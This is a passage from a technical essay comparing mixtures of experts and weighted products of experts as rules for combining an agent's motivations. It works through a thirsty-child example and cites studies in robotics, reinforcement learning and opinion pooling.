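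Jordan and Jacobs trained the tree with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates each expert's credit for every case, as above. The maximisation step refits each expert to all the cases, weighting each case by the expert's credit for it, and refits the gates to predict the credits from the input alone. Repeating these steps never makes the data less likely under the model, but the process may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

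On a simulated robot arm with four joints, a tree of 16 experts needed 35 passes through the data, while an ordinary network needed 5,500. The ordinary network was slightly more accurate, with an average relative error of 0.09 against 0.10, but its average excludes five of its ten runs, which never reached a reasonable error. Each EM pass for the tree requires solving a set of regression problems, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in passes.

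### From predictions to actions

To use a mixture as a policy, the agent draws one expert with a probability equal to its weight and then draws an action from that expert's distribution. Learning from rewards provides no target, but an expert's credit for the chosen action has the same form as before:

$$h_m = \frac{g_m f_m(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the child grabs the glass and gets burnt. Thirst contributed 0.63 of the total probability of 0.631, so it gets 99.8% of the credit for the grab. A standard policy-gradient update, which makes punished actions less probable, would lower the probability of grabbing under thirst. It would also shift some of the gate's weight from thirst to caution, so caution would be in control more often, but it would barely change caution's own distribution.

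When actions are continuous, drawing one expert differs from averaging the experts' outputs. *CMoE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot controller that outputs a weighted sum of its experts' proposed actions. This can work well if the proposals are similar. But if one expert would pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may lead straight into it. Hinton's lecture notes give the example of forecasting the Canadian dollar's value on the day after a referendum in Quebec. If it will be worth either 70 or 75 cents, a forecast of 72.5 cents is wrong in both cases, whereas a mixture of distributions can assign probability to both values.

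### Why no expert has a veto

If caution lowers its probability of grabbing from 1% to exactly zero, grabbing becomes impossible in a product. In the mixture above, where caution has a weight of 0.1, the probability of grabbing only falls from 63.1% to 63.0%. An expert's contribution to an action's probability is never negative, so the most it can do against an action is to contribute nothing. If expert m gives action a zero probability, then

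$$\pi(a) = (1-g_m)\,\pi_{-m}(a)$$

where $\pi_{-m}$ is the mixture of all the other experts, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. An expert with a tenth of the weight can therefore reduce an action's probability by at most a tenth of what the others would give it. To bring grabbing below 5%, caution would need about 94% of the weight, and it could get this only at thirst's expense.

A mixture gives no single expert a veto, which is sometimes an advantage. In *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts*, Ubukata, Wang and colleagues (2026) use mixtures to guide a search for control strategies that keep aircraft from colliding. If one expert wrongly gives a crucial step in the search a low probability, the other experts can keep that step available. But the formula works the same way when the low probability is justified,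 so it also keeps a dangerous action available when only one expert correctly gives it a low probability.

A gate could in principle make up for this by giving caution nearly all the weight whenever caution strongly opposes an action. For that, it needs some information about the experts' distributions. The gate that Ubukata and colleagues designed has such information. Its score for each expert is

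$$x_m = a_m - \beta H_m + \gamma M_m$$

Here $a_m$ measures the expert's past performance on similar problems, $H_m$ is the entropy of its distribution, or how evenly the probability is spread, and $M_m$ is the gap between its two most probable actions. In the experiments, β and γ were both one.

A gate of this kind would not protect the thirsty child. If thirst and caution have equal records, thirst gets 56% of the weight, because it has an entropy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.45, while caution has an entropy of 0.72 and a gap of 0.19. Caution assigns almost no probability to grabbing the glass, but it splits the rest between asking and staying away, and the formula gives more weight to a motivation with a clear favourite. This may suit a search for the best next step, but it works badly for a motivation whose main role is to prevent one particular act.

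### Collapse, wrong gates and abrupt switching

An expert's early lead tends to grow and can leave that expert handling every case, which makes the mixture no different from a single network. *Revisiting Single-gated Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the gate should send cases to the experts most likely to succeed, but weaker experts need cases to improve. A random advantage at the start can make the problem worse.

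Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, found that experts can go unused even on a very simple task. They trained five experts and a gate together on images of handwritten digits, and the gate used only three of the experts. To test whether this division was a good one, they also trained a gate with experts that had each learned two digits. They froze both gates and trained new experts under each. Test error was 12% with the gate from joint training and 8% with the gate that had learned the even division. Joint training had settled on a poor division early and then reinforced it. However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues calculated the loss on the weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so part of the problem may come from the kind of blending that Jacobs and colleagues had warned against.

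Designers usually counter collapse by adding a term to the training objective. Without one, a motivation with almost no weight would get almost no credit, so it would have little chance to recover. *GEM* (2026), which concerns learning from recorded actions, adds a bonus for spreading the weight in each situation. *LooperMuscle* (2026), a system for controlling humanoid robots, instead penalises uneven weights only on average over many situations. In a model of motivations, a bonus in each situation encourages several motivations to share control at the same moment, while balance on average allows one motivation to have full control in the kitchen and another in the garden.

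A gate can also give the most weight to the wrong expert. In the aircraft experiments, each expert did well only on problems with numbers of planes and altitude levels similar to those in its training. Choosing a single expert is therefore risky when a mistake cannot be undone, and Ubukata and colleagues averaged all the experts' distributions instead. Their mixture solved a substantially wider range of problems than any single expert. But averaging helps little if the gate gives nearly all the weight to the wrong expert, and training tends to make the weights this uneven. Nowlan and Hinton report that after learning, the gate nearly always gave one expert a weight close to one.

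Confident gates can also make behaviour change abruptly. With two experts, Jordan and Jacobs show that the weight of one of them is a logistic function of the input. In the simplest case this is

$$g_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kx}}$$

where x might be the strength of the child's thirst minus the apparent heat of the stove. If k is 1, a change in x from −0.5 to 0.5 raises thirst's weight from 38% to 62%. If k is 20, the same change takes it from almost zero to almost 100%. A slightly drier throat could then turn a child who stays away into one who reaches across the stove.

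Even when the weights stay constant, behaviour can be erratic if the agent draws a new expert at every step. Suppose reaching the glass takes ten movements and thirst has a weight of 0.9. The chance that thirst controls all ten is 35%, so the child will usually hesitate. An agent can avoid this by keeping one expert in control for a while, as Shabadi and Mallik's robot does between auctions. But then thirst will still be in control if the child doesn't notice the glowing stove until halfway through the movement.

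## How the two rules differ in behaviour

A product and a mixture can combine the same motivations and still produce quite different behaviour. The difference is clearest when thirst and caution favour opposite actions equally strongly. Suppose that thirst alone gives grabbing the glass a probability of 0.80, asking an adult 0.19 and staying away 0.01, while caution alone gives 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. Each motivation makes the action favoured by the other very unlikely, but both leave some chance of asking.

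With equal weights, the mixture gives grabbing a probability of (0.80 + 0.01)/2, or 40.5%. Staying away has the same probability, and asking remains at 19%. In the plain product, the values for grabbing and staying away are each 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, while the value for asking is 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.0361. After rescaling so that the three values sum to 1, asking has a probability of 69%. The weighted products in the table raise each motivation's probabilities to the power of its weight before multiplying them.

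| Rule | Grab | Ask | Stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, equal weights | 40.5% | 19.0% | 40.5% |
| Plain product | 15.4% | 69.3% | 15.4% |
| Weighted product, exponents of one half | 24.2% | 51.5% | 24.2% |
| Mixture, thirst 0.9 and caution 0.1 | 72.1% | 19.0% | 8.9% |
| Weighted product, thirst 0.9 and caution 0.1 | 71.5% | 26.3% | 2.1% |

Once thirst has 90% of the weight, grabbing is the most likely action under both rules, with almost the same probability, but staying away is about four times as likely under the mixture as under the product. If thirst had all the weight, both rules would return thirst's distribution. The rules therefore differ clearly only under co-activation, when both motivations have substantial weight.

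This near-agreement also depends on how low a probability caution gives to grabbing. Suppose caution gives asking a probability of 0.20, staying away almost 0.80, and grabbing only one in ten billion. With caution weighted at 0.1, grabbing then falls to 28% in the weighted product, and asking becomes the most likely action at 66%. The mixture still gives grabbing 72%. Asking overtakes grabbing in the product when caution's probability for grabbing falls below about one in two million.

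Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive both rules from the KL divergence, which helps to explain the contrast. If the weights sum to one, the weighted product is the policy π that minimises the first of these sums, and the mixture is the one that minimises the second:

$$\sum_m w_m\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, f_m) \qquad\qquad \sum_m w_m\, \mathrm{KL}(f_m \,\|\, \pi)$$

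The first sum is large if π often chooses an action that some expert nearly rules out, so a product rarely chooses such actions. The second is large if π hardly ever chooses an action that some expert strongly favours, so a mixture still chooses those actions some of the time.

Engineers face the same trade-off when they combine readings from several sensors to track moving targets. According to the survey *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), weighted products are more sensitive to missed detections, where a sensor fails to register a real target, while mixtures are more sensitive to clutter, where a sensor registers a target that isn't there. By analogy, an unjustified veto does more damage in a product, and an unjustified preference does more in a mixture.

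The survey also describes the Hölder pools, a family of rules between the two. Such a rule raises the experts' probabilities to a power α, averages them, raises the average to the power 1/α and rescales. Setting α to one gives the mixture, and letting it approach zero gives the weighted product. With equal weights and α at one half, the child asks 28% of the time. An agent's motivations could combine by one of these intermediate rules, so evidence against the mixture is not necessarily evidence for the product, or vice versa.

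### Compromise and alternation

A mixture takes a weighted average of its experts' probabilities, so it cannot give an action more probability than the expert that most favours it. Both motivations give asking a probability of 19%, so every mixture of them does too. If the child asks 69% of the time when both motivations are active, the behaviour does not come from a mixture of these two distributions.

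This test needs at least three actions if the product's exponents sum to one. With only two actions, the product's odds are a weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds, so the combined probability lies between the experts' probabilities, as it does in a mixture. With three actions, one that is no expert's favourite can gain probability when each of the other two has a low probability under at least one expert.

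Even when there are only two actions, a plain product can give one of them a higher probability than any single motivation does, because it amplifies agreement. If two motivations each give asking a 90% probability and grabbing 10%, their product gives asking a probability of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. A mixture, or a product whose exponents sum to one, would leave it at 90%.

Irrelevant motivations also affect the two rules differently. The child's love of dinosaurs gives each of the three actions a probability of one third, so including it in a plain product changes nothing. In an equal mixture with thirst, it would raise the probability of staying away from 1% to 17% and lower that of grabbing from 80% to 57%. A mixture's gate therefore has to detect irrelevant motivations and give them no weight. The same is true of a weighted product whose exponents must sum to one, because any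 weight on dinosaurs leaves less for thirst.

Over many visits to the kitchen, the child under an equal mixture grabs the glass on about two visits in five and stays away on another two, while the child under a plain product usually compromises by asking. The frequencies of single choices don't prove that one motivation was in control each time, but pairs of choices are more informative. Suppose there are also biscuits behind the stove, and that each motivation treats reaching for them exactly as it treats grabbing the glass, with the two choices independent under either motivation alone. If one draw of the gate settles both choices, the child will reach for both on 32% of visits, because thirst is usually in control when either happens. Independent choices with the same individual frequencies would both occur on only 16% of visits. In a product the two choices stay independent, and the child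 reaches for both on about 2% of visits.

This test works only if the context stays fixed. If the child is thirstier on some days than on others, the two choices will tend to occur together under a product too.

### Removing and splitting options

Removing an option lets us test the rules without measuring each motivation separately. Suppose the child can no longer stay away and must either grab or ask, and each motivation keeps the same odds between these two. Thirst then favours grabbing by 81% to 19%, and caution favours asking by 95% to 5%. An equal mixture gives asking 57% and grabbing 43%. When the child could also stay away, grabbing was more than twice as probable as asking, so removing that option reversed their order. This happens because caution had most of its probability on staying away, and nearly all of it moves to asking.

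Under the plain product, asking is 4.5 times as probable as grabbing both before and after the option is removed. As *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out for weighted products in general, removing options leaves the ratios between the remaining ones unchanged, because only the normaliser changes. A mixture could give the same result if its gate raised thirst's weight from 50% to 83% when the option was removed. The test therefore assumes that the gate's weights, or a product's exponents, stay the same when the options change.

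Splitting an option in two can lower its total probability under a product, but not under a mixture. Suppose the child can ask either parent. The father pours juice at once, so thirst assigns a probability of 0.18 to asking him and 0.01 to asking the mother. The mother turns off the stove first, so caution assigns 0.18 to asking her and 0.01 to asking him. Each motivation still assigns 0.19 to asking in total, and so does any mixture of them. But in the plain product, the chance that the child asks either parent drops from 69% to 18%. With exponents of one half, it drops from 52% to 32%.

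A product therefore favours a compromise only if the motivations support the same specific act. Here both motivations support asking, but each supports a version that the other nearly rules out. A product is also sensitive to how the modeller lists the actions. If the choice of parent made no difference to either motivation, and each split its 0.19 equally between the parents, the plain product would still give asking only 53%. With exponents of one half, this split would not change the result.

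### Why one distribution cannot identify the rule

A researcher who observes only the child's combined behaviour in one situation cannot tell which rule produced it. If the child grabs 40.5% of the time, asks 19% and stays away 40.5%, an equal mixture of thirst and caution gives exactly these frequencies. So does a plain product of the same thirst and a stronger caution that gives grabbing a probability of 0.012, asking 0.024 and staying away 0.964. Dividing each observed frequency by thirst's probability for that action, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives the stronger caution's probabilities.

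The same ambiguity arises when a mixture reproduces a product's frequencies. The plain product of the original motivations gives asking 69.3%, and grabbing and staying away about 15.4% each. An equal mixture would give the same frequencies if one expert gave 29.7% to grabbing, 69.3% to asking and 1.0% to staying away, and the other swapped the values for grabbing and staying away.

Lee and colleagues prove a general version for products. Any distribution that gives some probability to each of finitely many outcomes can be written as a weighted product of any chosen number of different experts, with almost any chosen weights that sum to one. They choose all the experts except one freely and then solve for the last, as in the calculation above. Because such experts exist for any policy with no zero probabilities, their existence is no evidence that a network contains matching parts. Lee and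 colleagues say that their decompositions need not correspond to any identifiable circuit. Since the number of experts can also be chosen freely, behaviour in one situation doesn't show how many motivations there are.

Removing one motivation at a time would help narrow down how they combine. A researcher could give the child water to see what caution does alone, then turn off the stove to see what thirst does alone. In a neural network, the equivalent would be disabling one component at a time. If the separate measurements gave the two original distributions, and the child asked 69% of the time with both motivations active, the results would rule out a mixture.

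The weights are usually unknown, but one quantity distinguishes the rules in this example without them:

$$R = \frac{\pi(\text{grab})\,\pi(\text{stay away})}{\pi(\text{ask})^2}$$

R is 0.22 for thirst alone and for caution alone. In any product of the two with non-negative exponents, R is 0.22 raised to the sum of the exponents, so it never exceeds one. R is about 4.5 in the equal mixture, and it is above one in every mixture that gives each motivation at least 5% of the weight.

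This test works only if each intervention changes one motivation without changing the other. If the child's motivations share one model of the world, as Udell thinks shards may, turning off the stove could change thirst's distribution as well as caution's. Drinking water might also calm the child and so weaken caution. The researcher would then be comparing the combined behaviour with versions of the two motivations that were never active together. Repeating the experiment at several levels of thirst would help, because the same pair of distributions would have to fit the results at every level.

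### Whether every motivation can gain

Both rules settle conflicts, but a motivation could still do worse under the combined policy than it would alone. Lee and colleagues ask whether all the members of a group can do better together. They treat the log-probability that an expert gives to an outcome as the expert's welfare if that outcome occurs. An expert's gain from joining the group is its expected log-probability under the combined policy π minus its expected log-probability under its own distribution:

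$$\Delta_m = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log f_m] - \mathbb{E}_{f_m}[\log f_m] = H(f_m) - H(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, f_m)$$

H is again the entropy. An expert gains if the combined policy is more concentrated than the expert's own distribution by enough to make up for the divergence between the two.

In a mixture, the experts cannot all gain. To prove this, Lee and colleagues add up the gains, each multiplied by the expert's weight:

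$$\sum_m w_m \Delta_m = \Big(\sum_m w_m H(f_m) - H(\pi)\Big) - \sum_m w_m\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, f_m)$$

Averaging different distributions spreads the probability out, so the mixture's entropy is always higher than the average of the experts' entropies. The bracket is therefore negative, and the last term lowers the total further. If the weighted sum of the gains is negative, at least one expert's gain must be negative.

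Lee and colleagues give the intuition that a mixture amounts to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one member of a group, who then decides alone. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) distinguishes two standards for such lotteries. A lottery is ex-post efficient if every outcome it can produce is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. Ex-ante efficiency also requires that no other lottery would be better for someone and worse for nobody, so a lottery can be efficient ex post but not ex ante.

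Suppose the child's thirst values grabbing at 1, staying away at 0 and asking at 0.8, while caution values grabbing at 0, staying away at 1 and asking at 0.8. All three outcomes are Pareto optimal. But a coin toss between grabbing and staying away is worth 0.5 to each motivation, so both would do better if the child always asked. If asking were worth 0.3 to each, both would do better with the coin toss. When the motivations are symmetrical, the plain product gives both a higher expected value than the equal mixture exactly when asking is worth more than 0.5.

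Under a weighted product all the experts can gain by their own log scores, but not if there are only two outcomes, A and B. If expert m gives A a probability of $x_m$ and the product gives it x, the expert's gain is

$$\Delta_m = (x - x_m)\log\frac{x_m}{1-x_m}$$

When two experts' distributions differ, $x$ lies strictly between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If both favour A, the product gives A a probability between theirs, so the expert that favours A less strongly gains and the other loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose, because the product gives each expert's favoured outcome less probability than that expert does.

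With three outcomes, two experts can both gain. Suppose one gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.3999, 0.6 and 0.0001, and the other gives them the same probabilities in reverse order. With exponents of one half, the product gives the middle outcome 98% and each of the others about 1%. The table compares each expert's expected log score in this case with the scores of thirst and caution.

| Experts | Alone | Equal mixture | Product, exponents of one half |
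|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3999, 0.6, 0.0001) and its mirror image | −0.674 | −2.332 | −0.605 |
| Thirst and caution | −0.540 | −2.271 | −2.026 |

The first pair gains under the product because both experts assign the highest probability to the same option, which becomes almost certain. Each expert's second choice becomes very unlikely because the other expert assigns it a probability close to zero.

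Thirst and caution favour different actions, and both lose by joining. No other rule for combining them could make both gain, because thirst's expected score exceeds −0.540 only if the child grabs the glass at least 78% of the time, and caution's exceeds it only if the child stays away at least 78% of the time. Both still do better under the product than under the mixture. Lee and colleagues prove that, for groups of any size, there are sets of experts that cannot all gain, whatever positive weights are used.

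Their general example of a group that gains works like the first pair. Every expert is almost certain of the same default outcome, gives a small probability ε to a private outcome of its own, and gives far less to the others' private outcomes. The weighted product nearly eliminates the private outcomes. As ε shrinks, each expert gains on the order of ε log(1/ε) from lower entropy but loses only on the order of ε from divergence, so every expert gains overall when ε is small enough.

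Even then, an expert can gain while one of its parts loses. Lee and colleagues show this for an expert that is itself a weighted product of smaller experts. For example, a friendship-shard might do well in combination with the agent's other shards while a subshard that favours telling jokes does worse than it would alone.

### Whether log-probability measures welfare

These results depend on treating an expert's log-probabilities as its welfare. Lee and colleagues give two main reasons for this. First, training pushes up the log-probability that a language model gives to real text. Second, log-probabilities behave like utilities. If an expert's distribution is a softmax of its utilities, taking logarithms recovers the utilities up to a constant. Applying a softmax to the weighted sum of the experts' utilities then gives the weighted product of their distributions.

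The first reason is weak for components. If a component is treated as an expert, its gain in Lee and colleagues' sense measures how much probability it gives to whatever the network as a whole does. Training scores only the whole network, on text that already exists, so a component could gain without making the network any better at its task.

The second reason is stronger. It holds even if the softmax first divided the utilities by an unknown positive number, because that rescaling doesn't change whether a utility's expected value rises or falls. But it assumes that a low probability reflects a strong dislike. The child who always wants the blue cup but gives it up without complaint would give the red cup a very low probability, so the measure would wrongly rate getting the red cup as very bad. A child who has never thought of asking an adult might also give asking a tiny probability without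 minding it.

The measure also gives higher scores for certainty. An expert's expected log score is highest when its most probable outcome always occurs, even if its own distribution includes several outcomes. In the example, each of the mirror-image experts scores −0.674 alone, but would score −0.511 if the middle outcome always occurred. Squaring one expert's probabilities and rescaling them would raise its score to −0.636. Much of the gain from combining the experts is therefore greater consistency, which each could achieve alone. For a motivation that favours variety, such as a taste for different meals, greater consistency would not be a gain.

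The proof that a mixture's experts cannot all gain works for any strictly proper scoring rule, not only the logarithm. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true distribution. The quadratic score, which uses squared errors, is also strictly proper, so switching to it would not let all the experts gain. For each rule, the proof uses that rule's own measures of spread and divergence in place of entropy and KL divergence.

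The choice of score does matter when the aim is to combine forecasts well. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a theorem by Neyman and Roughgarden under which every proper scoring rule has a matching way to combine experts, one that guarantees the largest possible improvement over trusting one expert at random. The matching method is a weighted product for the logarithmic score and a mixture for the quadratic score. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* illustrates this with a forecaster who subcontracts several experts, pays them in proportion to their weights, and wants the best worst-case profit. The theorem concerns the score of the combined forecast, though, not how well off each expert is by its own standards.

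### Axioms for combining opinions

Statisticians have long compared rules for combining distributions, called opinion pools, by the general requirements, or axioms, that each rule satisfies. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed this work, mainly for groups of experts seeking consensus about an uncertain quantity. A later review, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), also mentions a single person whose different "selves" disagree about how safe mountaineering is. The axioms were meant as standards for good pooling, but for motivations they can also describe behaviour to look for.

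Eventwise independence is an axiom requiring that the combined probability of an event depend only on the probabilities the experts give that event. For example, if both motivations give asking a probability of 19%, the combined probability of asking can't depend on how each divides that 19% between the parents. A second axiom, unanimity preservation, requires that if all the experts have the same distribution, the combined distribution matches it. Dietrich and List report that with more than two possible outcomes, mixtures with fixed weights are the only rules that satisfy both axioms.

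This result leaves little room for a motivation that affects only certain acts. If caution had extra weight for grabbing but not for asking, the weights would vary with the event, and Dietrich and List explain that such weights can produce numbers that are not a valid probability distribution. A gate can raise caution's weight when the stove is hot, but the weight must then be the same for every action.

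Weighted products whose weights sum to one satisfy a different axiom, external Bayesianity. Suppose a new fact multiplies each expert's probability for an outcome, before rescaling, by a factor L that depends on the outcome but not on the expert. The axiom requires the result to be the same whether the fact is taken into account before or after the experts' probabilities are combined. If the experts update first, the product contains L raised to each expert's weight. Because the weights sum to one, these powers multiply to L, which is the same factor that updating after combination would apply. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, only products of this kind satisfy the axiom.

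With a mixture, it matters whether new information is applied before or after the motivations are combined. Suppose the child learns that the glass is almost empty, which makes grabbing ten times less likely relative to the other actions. Updating thirst and caution separately and then mixing them equally gives a 14% chance of grabbing, while mixing them first and then updating gives 6%. In the separate updates, caution's probability of grabbing is already so low that it can hardly fall further, and most of the probability that thirst removes from grabbing goes to asking.

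The plain product fails the axiom too, because it counts a fact twice when both motivations adjust to it. But it satisfies a related axiom that Dietrich and List propose for private information. If only one expert learns something, the result should be the same whether that expert adjusts before pooling or the group adjusts afterwards. They prove that only the plain product, optionally multiplied by one fixed distribution, has this property.

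Amplifying agreement can make sense in the same circumstances. If several climate experts each raised their estimate of an event's probability to 90% because of separate evidence, the combined estimate should be above 90%. If they had all relied on the same evidence, going above 90% would double-count it.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can satisfy both external Bayesianity and the requirement that merging options before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterward, except one that always follows the same expert. In another paper, Genest found that two appealing axioms of group rationality also lead to such a rule.

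Lindley objected to judging pools by these inconsistencies, as did Genest and Zidek, because a group's distribution is not any one person's belief and need not behave like one. This defence is less convincing for motivations, because their combined distribution does belong to one agent. But an agent that learns from rewards may not be consistent in either respect. The child might react differently to the empty glass depending on whether the news changes thirst and caution separately, before they combine, or changes their combined distribution.

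## Products whose weights change with context

News about the glass can change how much thirst counts as well as what it favours. A gate can adjust the weight on thirst in a product, as it does in a mixture. An agent can add probabilities (a mixture) or log-probabilities (a product), and in either case the weights can be fixed or depend on the context.

| | Fixed weights | Weights that depend on the context |
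|---|---|---|
| **Adding probabilities** | Mixture with constant weights | Gated mixture of experts |
| **Adding log-probabilities** | Plain product, logarithmic opinion pool | Context-weighted product |

In a context-weighted product, a gate sets the exponent on each expert. If x is the context, the policy is

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \prod_m f_m(a \mid x)^{w_m(x)}, \qquad w_m(x) \ge 0$$

An exponent of one leaves an expert's distribution unchanged, and a larger exponent sharpens it. An exponent of zero turns every positive probability into one, so the expert has no more influence than a uniform distribution would.

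If each expert's distribution is a softmax of logits, the exponent multiplies those logits. An expert with the same information as the gate could therefore produce the same effect by scaling its own logits. A separate gate makes a difference when it has information that the experts lack, or when training changes the gate but not the experts.

The exponents in a context-weighted product don't have to sum to one, so thirst and caution can both have full weight beside a hot stove. In a gated mixture, thirst can gain weight only if another motivation loses it. If every weight in the product is zero, the policy is uniform and the child acts at random, so the agent needs an expert that supplies its default behaviour.

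### Multiplicative compositional policies

*MCP* (Peng, Chang and colleagues, 2019), short for multiplicative compositional policies, used a context-weighted product to control animated characters in a physics simulation. People can walk, talk and carry a box at the same time. A mixture that uses one expert at a time needs an expert for every such combination, so three ways of walking and four ways of holding the arms would require 12 experts. A product could cover the same combinations with seven, as long as the walking experts have little influence on the arms and the arm experts have little on the legs.

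The policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{1}{Z(s,g)} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s)^{w_i(s,g)}$$

where Z is the normaliser. The experts receive only the state s, which describes the positions and velocities of the parts of the body. The gate also receives the goal g, such as the direction in which to walk, and gives each expert a weight between zero and one.

Peng and colleagues gave the goal only to the gate, not to the experts, for two reasons. An expert that received the goal could learn to handle every goal by itself, which would leave the others with nothing to learn. Without that information in the experts, the character can pursue different goals only by combining the experts differently, so they have to develop distinct skills. The experts can also be reused in a new task whose goals come in a different format, because only the gate has to process the goals.

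Each expert supplies a Gaussian distribution for every action parameter, such as the target angle of a joint. Suppose expert i has mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ for one parameter. Raising a Gaussian to the power wᵢ multiplies its squared term by wᵢ, and adding the logarithms gives another Gaussian, with mean μ and variance v:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i (w_i/v_i)\,\mu_i}{\sum_i w_i/v_i} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{v} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{v_i}$$

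Precision is the inverse of variance, so μ is a precision-weighted mean. The gate gives each expert only one weight, but an expert can still strongly influence some parameters and barely affect others, depending on its variances.

Suppose the child reaches across the stove, and the action consists of the hand's speed and its height above the hot ring. Thirst has a low variance for speed, and caution has a low variance for height. The table gives invented means, with variances in brackets.

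| | Speed (cm per second) | Height (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst | 40 (25) | 10 (400) |
| Caution | 20 (400) | 50 (25) |
| Product, both weights 1 | 38.8 (23.5) | 47.6 (23.5) |
| Product, thirst 1 and caution 0.1 | 39.9 (24.8) | 34.6 (153.8) |

When both motivations have full weight, the child reaches fast and high, which largely satisfies both. A mixture would usually produce either a fast, low reach or a slow, high one. When caution's weight drops to 0.1, the speed hardly changes, but the hand comes 13 centimetres closer to the ring and the height of the reach becomes much less predictable.

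### Eight experts and a new gate for each task

Peng and colleagues first trained eight experts and a gate together to imitate recorded movements. A two-legged character and a humanoid learned from 230 seconds of motion capture of people walking and turning. A Tyrannosaurus rex with 55 degrees of freedom learned from 11 seconds of animation. The researchers then froze the experts and trained a new gate for each new task, such as walking in a changing direction, carrying a box to a table or dribbling a football to a target.

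They compared this with a gated mixture that also had eight frozen experts, no goal input to the experts and a new gate for each task. They also compared it with a latent-space model, in which a retrainable network produced eight numbers and a single frozen network turned them into actions. Scores are average returns over about 100 episodes, on a scale from zero to one, with three training runs per method.

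| Task | Context-weighted product | Gated mixture | Latent-space model | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, heading | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.970 | 0.927 |
| Biped, carrying | 0.575 | 0.013 | 0.456 | 0.027 |
| Biped, dribbling | 0.782 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 0.072 |
| Humanoid, dribbling | 0.805 | 0.043 | 0.751 | 0.076 |
| T-Rex, dribbling | 0.781 | 0.070 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Ant, new directions | 0.812 | not reported | 0.745 | 0.951 |

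Every method could make the biped walk in a given direction. The mixture failed at carrying and dribbling, doing about as badly as a network trained from scratch. The product did well on these tasks and was the only method that taught the T-Rex to dribble.

In the last task, a simulated ant first learned to run in directions that covered three quarters of a circle, and then had to run in the remaining directions. The network trained from scratch did best. It could choose any action, whereas the frozen experts limited the actions a new gate could produce. If all the experts have the same variance for a parameter, the combined mean can't lie outside the range of their means, whatever the weights. Peng and colleagues found no noticeable difference in learning speed between four and eight experts, and the humanoid learned more slowly with 32.

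### Simultaneous skills and conflicting motives

These results are good evidence that a product can combine skills that a character needs at the same moment, but weaker evidence against mixtures in general. The mixture drew a new expert at every step, 30 times a second. Another method in the same comparison also used one expert at a time, but kept it for a whole walk cycle of about a second. It scored 0.546 at dribbling with the biped, against the mixture's 0.073, but only 0.001 at carrying. Its experts had also trained differently, each on its own recorded movement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching less often. Still, using one expert at a time can't fully explain the mixture's low score at dribbling.

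Engineers can also let an agent use several skills at once by giving each part of its body its own weights. The humanoid controller in *LooperMuscle* computes separate gating weights for each group of joints, so the upper and lower body can use different experts. Similarly, a person could walk while carrying a box by using one mixture for the legs and another for the arms.

The experts in Peng and colleagues' experiments also have little in common with motivations such as thirst and caution, each of which favours its own outcome. When the humanoid walked, one expert had its highest weight while the left leg supported the body, and another while the right leg did. This division appeared consistently across training runs. These experts correspond to phases of a step, and training adjusted all of them to increase one shared reward. None favoured an outcome that another opposed, because only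 the gate received information about the goal.

Conflicting motives often concern the same action parameter, and a Gaussian product combines them badly. Like the product of the Gaussians centred on 0 and 100, it peaks at a compromise that may be very improbable under both motives. Good performance at dribbling therefore doesn't show that an agent with this design would deal sensibly with conflicting motives.

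If the experts are Gaussians with equal variances and the weights sum to one, the product and the mixture have the same mean, which is the weighted average of the experts' means. A robot that always carries out the mean action will therefore behave identically under both rules.

Winter, Klüpfel and colleagues (2024), in *A context-adaptive policy framework for robust and reactive robotic manipulation*, combine three policies this way. One imitates human demonstrations, another steers the robot back towards familiar states, and the third attracts it to the goal. They describe a product as an "and" and a mixture as an "or", and call their method a mixture, but the robot carries out a weighted average of all three policies' proposals rather than choosing one. Urain, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning*, show that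 an older method of controlling robots by adding up the actions several policies propose is a special case of a product of experts.

### Later gates

Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues later reused Peng and colleagues' design in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024), with experts that learned without recorded movements. One program invented increasingly difficult tasks for a robot arm while four experts and a gate learned to solve them. The researchers then froze the experts and trained a new gate for each of six tasks that involved moving an object. In simulation, the arm succeeded at least 98% of the time on four of these tasks, including one with a wall in the way.

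The method did worst when the gripper was locked shut and the arm had to push a cube. The frozen experts were biased towards grasping, and the arm succeeded only 52% of the time. A product trained from scratch on this task, using a technique for learning from failed attempts, succeeded 92% of the time. As with the ant, a new gate could not make up for a skill the experts lacked. Jansonnie and colleagues also found that a product with no earlier training did no better overall than an ordinary network. They attribute their method's advantage to combining the design with varied practice.

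A gate can also be a planner that searches for good weights while the agent acts. *Hierarchical Policy Blending as Inference for Reactive Robot Control* (Hansel, Urain and colleagues, 2022) starts from simple hand-made policies, such as one that approaches a target and one that avoids obstacles. The planner repeatedly samples sets of exponents for these policies, simulates the motion each set would produce, and favours the sets that work best.

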